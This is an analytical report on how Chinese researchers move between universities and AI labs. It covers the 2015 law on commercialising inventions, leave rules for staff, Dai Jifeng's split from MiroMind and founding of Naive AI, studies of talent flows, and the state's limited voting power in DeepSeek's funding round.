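An invention that a professor makes as part of the job normally belongs to the university. The Law on Promoting the Transformation of Scientific and Technological Achievements, revised in August 2015, lets a public university decide for itself whether to sell the invention, license it or exchange it for shares in a company. The university keeps the income. If it negotiates the price privately, it must announce the invention and the proposed price internally, which gives colleagues a chance to object.

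The law also entitles the people who did the main work to at least half of the net income from a sale or licence, or at least half of the shares that the university receives. If the university uses the invention itself, they get at least 5% of the resulting operating profit each year for three to five years. Public universities can promise more than these amounts but not less. The original 1996 law set the minimum for a sale at 20%.

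The inventors' half applies only to the shares exchanged for the invention, which may be a small part of the company. In a hypothetical case, a university contributes patents worth 20 million yuan to a company, bringing its total capital to 100 million. The patents earn a 20% stake, so the inventors receive at least 10% of the company and the university keeps at most 10%. Under a 2016 State Council regulation, the heads of public universities and institutes may take their reward in cash but in principle not in shares.

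Under the 2015 law, researchers receive their reward only after the university has made a deal. In May 2020 the science ministry and eight other central bodies began a three-year trial that let 40 universities and institutes give researchers part-ownership of an invention, or the right to use it for at least ten years, before anyone had commercialised it. The trial excluded inventions that might affect national security. A founder who holds such a right can show investors that the company is unlikely to lose its technology in a later dispute with the university. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for taking this reform further.

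All of this suits a new drug or battery material better than a language model. Much of a model team's value is its experience in training models, which no patent covers, and many university groups have already published their code and model weights. A founder can also start from another company's open-weight model and may then need nothing from the university.

### Leave and part-time work

In March 2017 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security issued guidance for public institutions, which include state universities and research institutes. The guidance lets their researchers work part-time at a company, found one while keeping their job, or take leave to start one. Someone on leave can remain an employee of the university for up to three years and then return. Results achieved at the company can count toward promotion at the university.

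The ministry loosened the terms in December 2019. A founder whose company hasn't made a profit can extend the leave once, by up to three more years. Researchers who stay in their jobs can arrange flexible hours with the university. Even six years of leave may be too short for an AI lab, since Zhipu took longer than that to go public.

The university has to consent in every case. A researcher who wants to found a company while still working there applies in writing, and the university announces the arrangement internally. A researcher who takes leave signs an agreement with the university that covers the length of the leave, pay and benefits, confidentiality and the ownership of results.

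Tsinghua's own procedure is less clear. 凤凰网科技's *婉拒DeepMind、清华95后助理教授陈勇超官宣创业* (2026) covers a new Tsinghua recruit who had just announced a company. The reporter understands that the university lets full-time teachers found companies if they obey the law and go through its approval process, but the article does not describe the process or say whether the recruit had completed it. The national rules imply at least a written request and the university's consent. If the company uses a Tsinghua invention, the university must also set a price for it.

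### The main routes

Resignation is the simplest route, since it ends the university's claim on the founder's later work. But the founder also loses a title that may help with recruiting and fundraising. Press accounts in 2026 still describe the Tsinghua founders in this section as professors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such founders are on leave or hold dual posts, because the title is the same in both cases and the agreement with the university is normally private.

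Professors also commonly serve as a company's chief scientist, setting the research direction while a full-time manager runs the business. Zhu Jun of Tsinghua has this role at ShengShu, which makes video models, and his Tsinghua colleague Liu Zhiyuan has it at ModelBest, which makes small language models. The role takes less time than running a company, so it fits easily within the rules on part-time work. An advisory post officially takes even less time.

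Students can start companies without following the rules for university staff. Yin Qi and Tang Wenbin, who had studied at Tsinghua and interned at Microsoft Research Asia, founded the computer-vision company Megvii in 2011, according to 投中网's *最猛清华副教授，7个月融了27亿* (2026).

Jointly trained doctoral students usually join companies rather than found them. Their university awards the degree, but they do much of their research at a company or state institute, under a supervisor who works there. If the supervisor later starts a company, these students are obvious hires. Dai Jifeng, the founder of Naive AI, recruited at least two of his core colleagues this way.

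### Dai Jifeng's career and team

Dai earned his first degree and his doctorate in Tsinghua's automation department. After working at Microsoft Research Asia and SenseTime, he returned to the university in 2022 as an associate professor of electronic engineering. 投中网 describes the Tsinghua post as full-time, but Dai also joined Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state institute, that same year.

雷峰网 traces how he met the seven people around him at Naive AI.

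| Colleague | Tie to Dai | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Xizhou | Doctoral student whom Dai supervised at Microsoft; followed him to SenseTime | Object detection and video recognition |
| Sun Peng | Colleague at SenseTime | Systems for training models on many chips |
| Chen Yuntao | Contact from self-driving research | Driving videos for training world models |
| Wang Wenhai | Colleague at Shanghai AI Laboratory | Vision models; joint technical lead of InternVL 3.5 |
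| Chen Zhe | Colleague at Shanghai AI Laboratory | First author of the original InternVL paper |
| Luo Gen | Dai's postdoctoral researcher at the laboratory | Joint technical lead of InternVL 3.5 |
| Wang Weiyun | Doctoral student whom Dai co-supervised at the laboratory | First author of the InternVL 3.5 paper |

Zhu Xizhou has worked with Dai the longest. He was a joint doctoral student of Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China, and the two published a method for faster video recognition in 2017. Instead of running a slow neural network on every frame, as earlier systems did, their method ran it on a few key frames and used the movement between frames to carry the results over to the rest. This made recognition about five times faster, while accuracy on a standard street-scene test fell only from 71.1% to 69.2%.

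At SenseTime, Sun contributed a different skill, training neural networks quickly on many chips. His team trained a well-known image-recognition network in 90 seconds on 512 Nvidia chips, beating the previous record of four minutes. Training a large model requires this kind of work, though it attracts few academic citations.

Four of the seven came from the Shanghai laboratory, where they had led much of the work on InternVL, its best-known family of models. These open models handle images and text together. Dai's group includes the original paper's first author, the version 3.5 paper's first author and both technical leads of version 3.5. Wang Weiyun, born in 1999, had not yet finished his doctorate at Fudan University when 雷峰网 profiled the team in October 2026.

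The ties that 雷峰网 describes came through Microsoft, SenseTime and the state laboratory, and it does not identify any of the seven as one of Dai's students at Tsinghua. The rules on inventions would not compensate the laboratory for losing people it had helped to train, though it still has the InternVL models, which anyone can download. Some of the four may also have kept posts at the laboratory.

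### MiroMind

Before Naive AI, Dai worked with Chen Tianqiao, the founder of Shanda Group, who made his fortune in online games. *Chen Tianqiao intends to collaborate with Dai Jifeng to create the second* (Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily, August 2025) reported that Dai had joined a Shanda company and was preparing a new AI start-up. Within days the start-up, MiroMind, released tools for AI agents that do research online.

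*Entrepreneur Chen Tianqiao and Tsinghua AI Expert Launch Open-Source AGI Startup* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the team worked under Dai's direction. Chen had reportedly promised the team half the profits of the AI companies that Shanda was building up. The team would receive nothing from this promise until those companies made a profit, whereas founders' shares in a successful start-up can become very valuable within months.

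The partnership lasted about five months. MiroMind's *Realignment of Operational Focus and International Compliance Standards* (2026), a statement dated 18 January, described Dai as a "Technical Advisor" and ended that role immediately. It also reorganised the business so that MiroMind in Singapore would do all the AGI research and separate subsidiaries would sell AI applications in local markets.

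The title "Technical Advisor" is hard to reconcile with the August reports that Dai led the research and was preparing the company. 投中网 calls him the company's co-founder. The title could matter in a dispute over who owns the technology. Under Chinese patent law, an employer, including a temporary one, can own inventions that its staff make while carrying out its tasks or mainly with its resources. Calling Dai an adviser distances the company from him, but it may also weaken any claim that his work there belonged to MiroMind. Tsinghua could also have had a claim to work he did while employed as a professor.

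### Two accounts of the split

Dai told the Washington Post that he left MiroMind because it had tried to force him to move overseas, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus*. Chen denied it. Dai declined to comment to Bloomberg.

MiroMind accused Dai of a "business integrity breach" in an internal notice that reporters obtained in April 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Dispute over equity consideration?* (2026). According to the notice, Dai offered to resign on 15 January. He also offered MiroMind 15% of a new company in return for the legal use of MiroMind's intellectual property, and MiroMind let him take the main members of its core team in China. Dai had not responded publicly when the report appeared.

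At Naive AI's reported valuation of $1.42 billion, a 15% stake would be worth about $213 million. Later funding rounds would have diluted a stake that MiroMind received at the start, so the sum in dispute is probably smaller. GMT8 Press does not report whether the two sides signed a contract, so it is unclear whether Dai broke a binding promise or only made an offer during negotiations.

The two accounts can both be true. MiroMind's January statement gives Dai's account some support, since it moved all frontier research into the Singapore company. A researcher who wanted to stay in Beijing and work on AGI would have had little future at MiroMind. But the statement doesn't establish that anyone tried to force Dai to move, or settle whether he owed MiroMind shares for technology he took with him.

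It is also unclear how much MiroMind technology there was to take. Zhang reports that the company had openly released its models, training data, training tools and agent software. One of its models was based on Alibaba's Qwen. The licences generally allowed others to reuse this material, so the dispute more likely concerns unpublished work, the team, or the promise of shares.

Officials became involved after Dai left. Chen told Bloomberg that they contacted his team in March and cautioned it against transferring technology abroad on its own. He said they were satisfied once he explained his plan for strict barriers between the Chinese and foreign businesses. Ben's Bites' *Sources* relays a stronger Washington Post headline, in which the authorities "ordered" MiroMind not to send talent and research out of China.

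The March warning came too late to have caused the January resignation. But Meta had announced its purchase of Manus in December, and MiroMind had already stressed compliance with changing regulations in its January statement. Chen and Dai may have been reacting to the same risk, Chen by separating the Chinese business and Dai by staying in China. MiroMind later suspended its services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services after Meta and Manus*.

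### Naive AI's money and first model

Dai founded Naive AI in February 2026, within weeks of the split. Its registered name is 北京智衍慧生科技有限公司. Until September, its public presence was a website with a one-line slogan.

The company raised the reported $400 million in three rounds, according to Osawa. If all the money bought new shares and the share price rose each round, outside investors own at least 28% of the company at its $1.42 billion valuation (400 divided by 1,420). This is a minimum because investors in the earlier rounds would have paid less per share.

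No public report names a state investor in Naive AI. 投中网 presents the four known backers, led by Tencent and HongShan, as a partial list, so there may be others. The same article names the Shanghai Future Industries Fund as an investor in Pragmatik Labs, so its reporter wasn't leaving out all state funds. This makes a prominent state investor in Naive AI a little less likely, but a small or indirect one is still possible.

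In September 2026 Naive AI released its first open-weight model, Naive-N0.5-Flash, which writes code and helps with AI research. It has 309 billion parameters, can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and produces up to 2,000 tokens a second.

The Naive AI team built its model from MiMo-V2.5, an open model from the phone maker Xiaomi, and changed its attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In Xiaomi's model, some layers compared each token with the entire preceding text, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. The team replaced those layers with a DeepSeek method that selects a smaller number of relevant tokens.

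AI models did much of the development work, according to 投中网's summary of the company's technical report. The researchers set the goals and decided how to measure success. AI models then wrote the code for candidate designs, tested what each component contributed, and summarised the results. Several designs met the goals, and the researchers chose the easiest to build.

On this evidence, the first product owes more to Xiaomi and DeepSeek than to anything Tsinghua could have licensed. Most of Dai's colleagues were also known for their work in computer vision, while the model is for writing code. Investors were therefore betting that the group could succeed in another field, and they committed most or all of the $400 million before it released a model.

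### Four other academic ventures

The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026) describes Tsinghua as the institution behind Zhipu and many other start-ups. Three of the four companies below have founders on its staff, and the fourth company's founder studied there.

| Company | Founder and university post | Investors | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShengShu | Zhu Jun, Tsinghua professor | Alibaba Cloud, Baidu Ventures, China Internet Investment Fund | A "general world model", as a step toward AGI in physical settings |
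| ModelBest | Liu Zhiyuan, Tsinghua associate professor | Huawei's investment arm, Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | Efficient models that run on phones, cars and other devices |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, no confirmed post | Tencent, China Mobile, Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | AGI |
| Apex Intelligence | Chen Yongchao, Tsinghua assistant professor from August 2026 | None announced by July 2026 | Models that improve themselves and make discoveries |

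ShengShu, founded in early 2023, first became known for Vidu, a model that generates video. In April 2026 it raised 2 billion yuan in a round led by Alibaba Cloud, according to Reuters' *Chinese Startup Raises $293 Million to Tackle AGI with World Model* (2026). A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions, so a robot could use one to plan its movements. ShengShu gave no date for a commercial version of its world model. It had already released Motus, an open model for controlling robots, in December 2025.

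ShengShu's funding round also included the China Internet Investment Fund, which China's internet regulator and finance ministry set up. Reuters lists the fund among the other investors without mentioning its public ownership, so a reader who did not recognise the name could take ShengShu for a purely private company.

ModelBest, founded in 2022, aims at a different market from the labs competing to build the largest models. Its MiniCPM models are small enough to run on a phone, so the company needs less computing power. The Beijing fund that later bought shares in Zhipu and Moonshot invested in ModelBest in 2024.

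Yang runs Moonshot as a full-time founder, and the company's link to a university is his earlier work with Tang at Tsinghua. The rules on leave and dual posts therefore explain little about how the company began.

Chen Yongchao announced his company before starting his university job, the reverse of the usual order. He finished a joint doctorate at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2026, and turned down an offer from Google DeepMind and two from start-ups that use AI to automate research. He announced Apex Intelligence on 6 July and was due to start at Tsinghua's College of AI on 1 August. Technically, he did not yet need permission because he was not on staff, but he would need it to keep running the company once he started.

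Apex wants AI to propose research questions, design experiments and improve itself from the results. The best evidence that Chen can contribute to this is his work during an internship at Google. He was first author of the paper on TUMIX, a method in which several AI agents with different tools check one another's answers over repeated rounds. TUMIX raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, from 21.6% to 34.1%. It did this by combining copies of an existing model, which is still far from building a model that improves itself.

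When Chen announced Apex, the company was recruiting its first core members and had not announced a funding round. 凤凰网科技 reports that the early team already included people from Moonshot and Zhipu. Apex also planned small meetings for researchers and investors that week at ICML, a machine-learning conference in Seoul.

The three older companies all have a known state investor, while Naive AI and Apex, both founded in 2026, have none on record. Five companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is consistent with state funds investing after private investors have chosen which companies to back.

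## How many researchers are moving, and what draws them?

Nobody has published a count of the Chinese professors who have left for AI companies. Instead, the available studies mostly measure people changing companies, people returning from abroad, and new graduates going straight into labs. These studies suggest that China's frontier labs grow mainly by hiring young people who trained in China. Star researchers who return from abroad get more attention, but there are few of them.

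### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications that also records authors' employers and universities. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published Zegart and Johnston's update, which added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models. The percentages in the table are shares of the authors with a known affiliation.

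| | First five papers | All seven papers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known affiliation | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Of the 49 authors with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. The update adds that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart treat this as evidence that the United States fails to keep the people it trains, but the sample can't support that conclusion because it includes only people who had worked on a DeepSeek paper. A Chinese researcher who moved to California and stayed there would not normally be in it.

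The career histories also probably contain errors, because many Chinese researchers' names are identical when written in Latin letters. The authors' supposed American affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and ORCID, a registry that gives researchers identity numbers. The 2025 study shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026), which introduces a database of people at the leading Chinese labs, traces his career from Zhejiang University to his hedge fund and then DeepSeek, with no period in the United States.

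Mistakes of this kind probably exaggerate the authors' foreign experience and citations. Including support staff, however, may understate the share with foreign experience. DeepSeek's V3 paper has 197 authors, of whom about 30 label data and 17 work in business or compliance, jobs that give people less reason to have studied abroad. The main finding still looks sound, since Tech Buzz China independently found that DeepSeek's core researchers had all studied in China.

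### New graduates

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, examined the June 2026 vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. These labs asked technical applicants for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 years at American labs. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted campus vacancies, which made up nearly 20% of the engineering vacancies, as requiring no experience. Among vacancies that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years.

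Labs may not end up hiring the kind of people they advertise for, but the preference fits how they describe themselves. Liang has said that DeepSeek hires for ability over experience, and ByteDance has a programme called Top Seed for students and recent graduates. Government policy also contributes, because the education ministry wants universities to treat campus recruitment as the main way for graduates to find jobs.

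Tech Buzz China and a partner group, the China Research Collective, estimate that Chinese universities awarded around 605 AI doctorates in 2025, about 7.9 times as many as in 2015. About 79% of these graduates stay in China. The count probably covers only a selected group, since 605 is low for such a large country. The 79% includes people who stayed in universities, so it doesn't measure how many joined companies.

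### Returning from abroad

The clearest evidence on how many researchers return to China comes from a small sample. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started with 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States, 10 had gone to China and 3 were in other countries.

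Five of the ten who went to China became professors at leading universities. Two, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, founded companies, and two took senior jobs at large technology firms.

With a sample of only 100 people, the true rate of return could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The rate may also rise with time, since Tech Buzz China finds that Chinese AI researchers with foreign doctorates typically return after seven to ten years. Leaving the United States is common among US-trained scientists in general. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) followed people who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 1980 and 2019.

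The larger change has been in how many AI scholars move to the United States. That number has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the past year, according to a Stanford report covered by Fortune (2026). The United States still gains more AI scholars than it loses.

Researchers from China have become a much larger part of the field. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and looked up where their almost 4,000 authors had studied. Half had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Most of that increase had happened by 2022, when Sheehan and Zhuang put the share at nearly half. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of NeurIPS authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. China seems to have gained more from researchers who never left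 than from those who came back.

Returns by senior researchers are more visible. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent scientists from all fields who left American posts for China in 2026. Tech Buzz China lists at least five senior AI researchers who left employers such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft and returned to China in 2025 and 2026.

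### Yao Shunyu and Tencent

Yao Shunyu's career shows that a private company can attract such a researcher on its own. Born in 1998, he studied in the Yao Class, Tsinghua's elite computer science programme, and earned his doctorate at Princeton in 2024. At OpenAI he worked on Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and on the research tool Deep Research. Tencent hired him in late 2025, less than two years after his doctorate, when the usual gap is seven to ten years.

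Tencent made him chief AI scientist in the chief executive's office and put him in charge of its AI infrastructure and large language model departments. He also got access to the resources of a company that is spending heavily on AI. ChinaTechNews reports that Tencent's capital spending reached 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, up 176% from a year earlier, and that most of it went on AI computing and data centres. That quarter's spending was almost as much as the 60 billion yuan that the national AI fund has for all its investments.

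ChinaTechNews mentions no government talent programme in its account of the hiring. The Guangdong Party secretary visited Tencent about a year after Yao joined. Officials may have given Yao unreported help, such as local benefits for returnees, but Tencent had plenty to offer on its own.

### Moving between companies

Several of the best-documented moves between Chinese labs involve DeepSeek. Its former employees now lead work on ByteDance's Seed models and Xiaomi's MiMo models, according to Tech Buzz China. Teams also move together. Alibaba took over 01.AI's model and infrastructure teams, and the founding teams of Baichuan, MiniMax and StepFun each came largely from a single earlier employer.

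The DeepSeek study is little help in measuring such departures. It found 31 people named on all five early papers, and the update found 31 named on all seven. These should be the same people, since anyone on all seven was also on the first five. But they may not all have stayed, because a paper can credit people who have since left.

No public source gives a yearly turnover rate for the labs, though their pay offers suggest that they worry about it. *Chinese firms Bytedance and Tencent reportedly offer massive 150% pay increases*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that ByteDance raised its bonus budget by 35% and its budget for salary increases by 150%. The 150% in the headline is therefore growth in the total money set aside for raises, and individual salaries did not necessarily rise by that much. Tencent reportedly offered to double the salaries of some senior staff at competitors.

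Figures for AI workers in general may not reflect where the frontier labs are hiring. AI workers are moving to the Yangtze River Delta and to manufacturing cities as companies try to commercialise the technology, according to a report by the recruitment firm Liepin, covered in Caixin's *Shanghai Eclipses Beijing as China’s AI Talent Flocks to Manufacturing Hubs* (2026). Yet 63% of the vacancies that Wu and colleagues found at the six leading labs listed Beijing as a location.

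### Leaving a university: the American evidence

The best data on academics who join companies are American. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. The share of academics who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70% of those who moved were in industry five years later.

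Employment records matter here because researchers publish less after leaving a university. Those who moved to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than those who moved between universities, while their patents rose by 530%. A study that follows people only through their papers will lose many of them when they change jobs. Affiliation records are also incomplete. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which relies on them too, could establish the relevant country in only about 77% of cases, and recent papers were a particular problem.

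Companies also compete for people before they become professors. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched 150,000 computer scientists to their online career profiles. Among people with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. The share at six large American technology firms rose from 5% to 11%. About 45% of the sample had lived or worked in the United States, while China accounted for 6% at most, so these figures can't substitute for Chinese ones.

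The same economists tested whether publishing a paper helps someone get hired. ICLR, a major AI conference, publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so the economists could compare researchers whose first submissions were of similar quality but had different outcomes. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was strongest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Young researchers who publish well therefore attract industry offers in America too, where no education ministry is campaigning for such moves.

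After 2017, young American academics increasingly left for large, long-established firms, while moves to other companies stayed flat. Chinese researchers also join large firms, but several of China's leading labs are start-ups only a few years old. Unlike the United States, China has national rules that let researchers take leave to start a company and return to their university post. Side jobs are common in both countries, and Akcigit and colleagues found that American AI academics were earning a growing share of their income from this work.

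### Pay, shares and computing power

In the United States, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both adjusted for inflation. Academics who moved to industry earned 63% more than those who moved between universities. There is no comparable data set for China, where the evidence consists mostly of offers and advertisements. Semafor reported, for example, that a robotics start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist.

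Shares can be worth far more than a salary if a company does well. Semafor reports that ByteDance has offered its AI staff special stock options to keep them. An employee with HK$1 million of Zhipu shares at its listing would have had almost HK$14 million on paper at the price of the company's July 2026 share sale. Not every lab will do so well, and the available sources don't show how many researchers moved because of shares.

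Access to computing power is harder to separate from pay, because the companies with the most chips can usually also pay the most. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Google alone spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind, as much as the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research. A researcher who wants to train a large model therefore has a strong reason to leave a university in China or the US.

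The same motive gives researchers less reason to move from America to China, where advanced chips are scarcer. But Sheehan and Zhuang point out that Chinese companies now offer a chance to work on frontier models, which was rare five or ten years ago. Someone who wants to live in China no longer has to give up that kind of work.

### Talent programmes and American policy

China's best-known recruitment scheme, the Thousand Talents Program, began in 2008. By 2018 it had brought in more than 7,000 experts, mostly overseas Chinese, according to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025). Only about 100 were top AI researchers, or roughly ten a year. Some might have come without it, so its effect on AI could be even smaller.

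Local governments run their own recruitment schemes, including Shanghai's Pujiang programme and Shenzhen's Peacock Plan. RIETI's *China in Transition* says scientists are also attracted by China's research spending, which reached 3.61 trillion yuan in 2024. That money pays for laboratories and jobs, which last longer than a recruitment bonus. No available figures show how many frontier-lab researchers were recruited through these programmes.

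American policy has given researchers reasons to avoid the United States. From 2018, Chinese students faced visa restrictions and long delays, and prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yet 87 of the 100 established researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in the country throughout.

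US immigration policy probably has a larger effect on people who have not yet settled in the United States. Fortune (2025) suggests that uncertainty over immigration was leading Chinese students at American universities to apply to companies such as Manycore, a Hangzhou start-up that planned to hire nearly 100 engineers. Visa policy could explain part of the fall in scholars moving to the United States, but so could better opportunities in China, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

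### A loss to universities or a larger pool?

On balance, the data are consistent with universities and companies sharing a growing pool of researchers. Chinese universities produce many more AI doctorates than they did a decade ago, and most of these graduates stay in the country. American employers have also drawn on the larger supply. In 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2019 share at 27%.

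Chinese universities and companies also work together closely. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted papers at leading conferences with both university and company authors, and Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Peking universities had the most. Times Higher Education's *Can China’s universities power it to victory in the global AI race?* describes joint laboratories that give students experience of current technology. Students there can contribute to a company's work before graduating, without the university losing staff.

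The pool of researchers can grow and still lose a few people who are hard to replace, such as the model builders who left BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory for start-ups. These moves may also mean that less research is published. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the moves to large American firms in their sample reduced the number of public AI papers by about 1,050 a year, though they warn that the figure is rough. Moves to Chinese labs that publish their methods may cause a smaller loss, but no one has measured it.

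## How much control does the state gain over a private lab?

The Chinese state gets few votes from its shares in the leading private labs. Zhipu's founders can outvote any of the city funds that invested in it, and almost all the state money in DeepSeek came without voting rights. Officials have more power through laws that apply to every AI company in the country, including those with no state shareholder.

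### DeepSeek's first outside round

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, strengthened his control of the company before any outsider invested. In April 2026 he put in more of his own money, raising his direct stake from about 1% to 34%, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, which cites Yicai Global. Including shares he held through other entities, he then owned about 84%.

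The round closed in mid-June. According to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), Liang himself supplied about 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the venture firms IDG Capital and Monolith put in about 3 billion each, and two other venture firms put in 1.5 billion each. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund added about 1 billion, bringing the total to about 51 billion.

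Commercial investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, with no votes in DeepSeek and no right to sell for five years, two people with direct knowledge of the deal told The Information. In return, they get preferential access to financial information and priority in later rounds, according to *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (Sun, 2026). The national AI fund was the only exception. It reportedly bought its shares directly, with votes and no lock-up.

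The fund invested 1 billion yuan, 2% of a round of about 50 billion, and got about 0.28% of a company worth roughly 351 billion. Tencent invested ten times as much and reportedly got no vote.

The fund's stake is too small to decide a shareholder vote. Under China's Company Law, changing a limited company's charter or merging it takes two thirds of the votes. Blocking the change therefore takes more than a third, which is over a hundred times the fund's stake. 动察Beating puts Liang's combined holding after the round at more than 75%, enough to pass such a resolution alone. The law does entitle a direct shareholder to read meeting minutes and financial reports and to ask to inspect the accounts, so the fund has a legal right to information that the other outside investors get only by contract.

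The fund may lose its freedom to sell. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and under Chinese securities rules, anyone who buys shares in the 12 months before a company applies to list cannot sell them for three years after the purchase. If DeepSeek applies at the end of 2026, as 动察Beating says it plans to, the fund could not sell before 2029 either.

### What the filings establish

DeepSeek has not published the terms of the deal. The best public evidence on the price is a filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker whose subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into one of the investing funds. The filing shows that this fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies that the whole company is worth 350.88 billion yuan, Reuters reported on 16 July. Jiuan Medical, another listed company, disclosed paying 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies a similar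 value of 357 billion yuan.

The filing discloses less than some coverage suggests. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cites it for the size of the round and the post-money valuation. Reuters points out that it does not specify whether the investors received new shares, existing shares or shares with different rights, so it establishes only the price of one transaction.

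The company registry shows that the investors' partnership owns 8.52% of DeepSeek and that Monolith owns 9.7% of the partnership, 东方财富网 reported in July. Monolith's indirect stake in DeepSeek is therefore about 0.826%, almost exactly the stake in Korrun's filing, so Korrun's money probably went through Monolith.

| Reported term | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Price implying a value of about 351 billion yuan | Korrun's filing; Jiuan Medical's is close |
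| National AI fund directly holds about 0.28% | Company registry |
| Other outside investors hold 8.52% through a partnership | Company registry |
| A firm 99% owned by Liang manages the partnership | Company registry |
| Partnership investors have no votes in DeepSeek | Unnamed sources; consistent with partnership law |
| National AI fund has votes | Unnamed sources; consistent with company law |
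| Five-year lock-up, and the fund's exemption from it | Unnamed sources only |
| Liang invested about 20 billion yuan | Unnamed sources only |

A lawyer would guess the voting terms from the registry alone. Chinese law puts the manager in charge of running a limited partnership, and it gives a company's direct shareholders votes in proportion to their capital unless the charter says otherwise. The lock-up can't be inferred this way.

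Liang's 20 billion yuan is the hardest item to trace. 动察Beating reports that his direct stake fell from 34% to about 31% when the outsiders invested, which is what would have happened if he had bought no new shares in his own name. He may have invested through another entity, or the press may be counting the capital he put in that April.

### The chip fund that did not lead

Early reports described a much larger role for the state. In May the Financial Times reported that the chip industry's "Big Fund" was in talks to lead DeepSeek's funding round at a valuation of about $45 billion. The Next Web's headline presented the deal as done, and on 19 May Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had taken its first outside investment, from the Chinese government.

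Jiang reported in June that Liang was the largest backer. The Big Fund did not lead the round, and the state investor that appeared in the registry was the national AI fund, one of the smallest participants. The Big Fund may still have an indirect interest, because it helped set up the AI fund.

The correction matters because people drew conclusions about control from the early version, in which a state fund led the round. The Next Web expected a state-backed lead investor to bring DeepSeek official customers and regulatory protection, along with pressure over content and doubts about its open releases, and concluded that the company would become "less independent". A state fund did not lead the round, though some of these effects may still happen for other reasons.

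### The July pause

Within weeks, DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round, seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. In late July, some prospective investors expected to sign within days, but DeepSeek told them they would not, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

The unnamed sources attributed the pause partly to Liang's frustration over leaks. A supposed transcript of his remarks to investors had gone viral. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript, which included comments on DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's lag behind the United States. These are awkward subjects for a company that officials like to present as a success, so someone in government could plausibly have complained too, but the reports cited here mention no such complaint.

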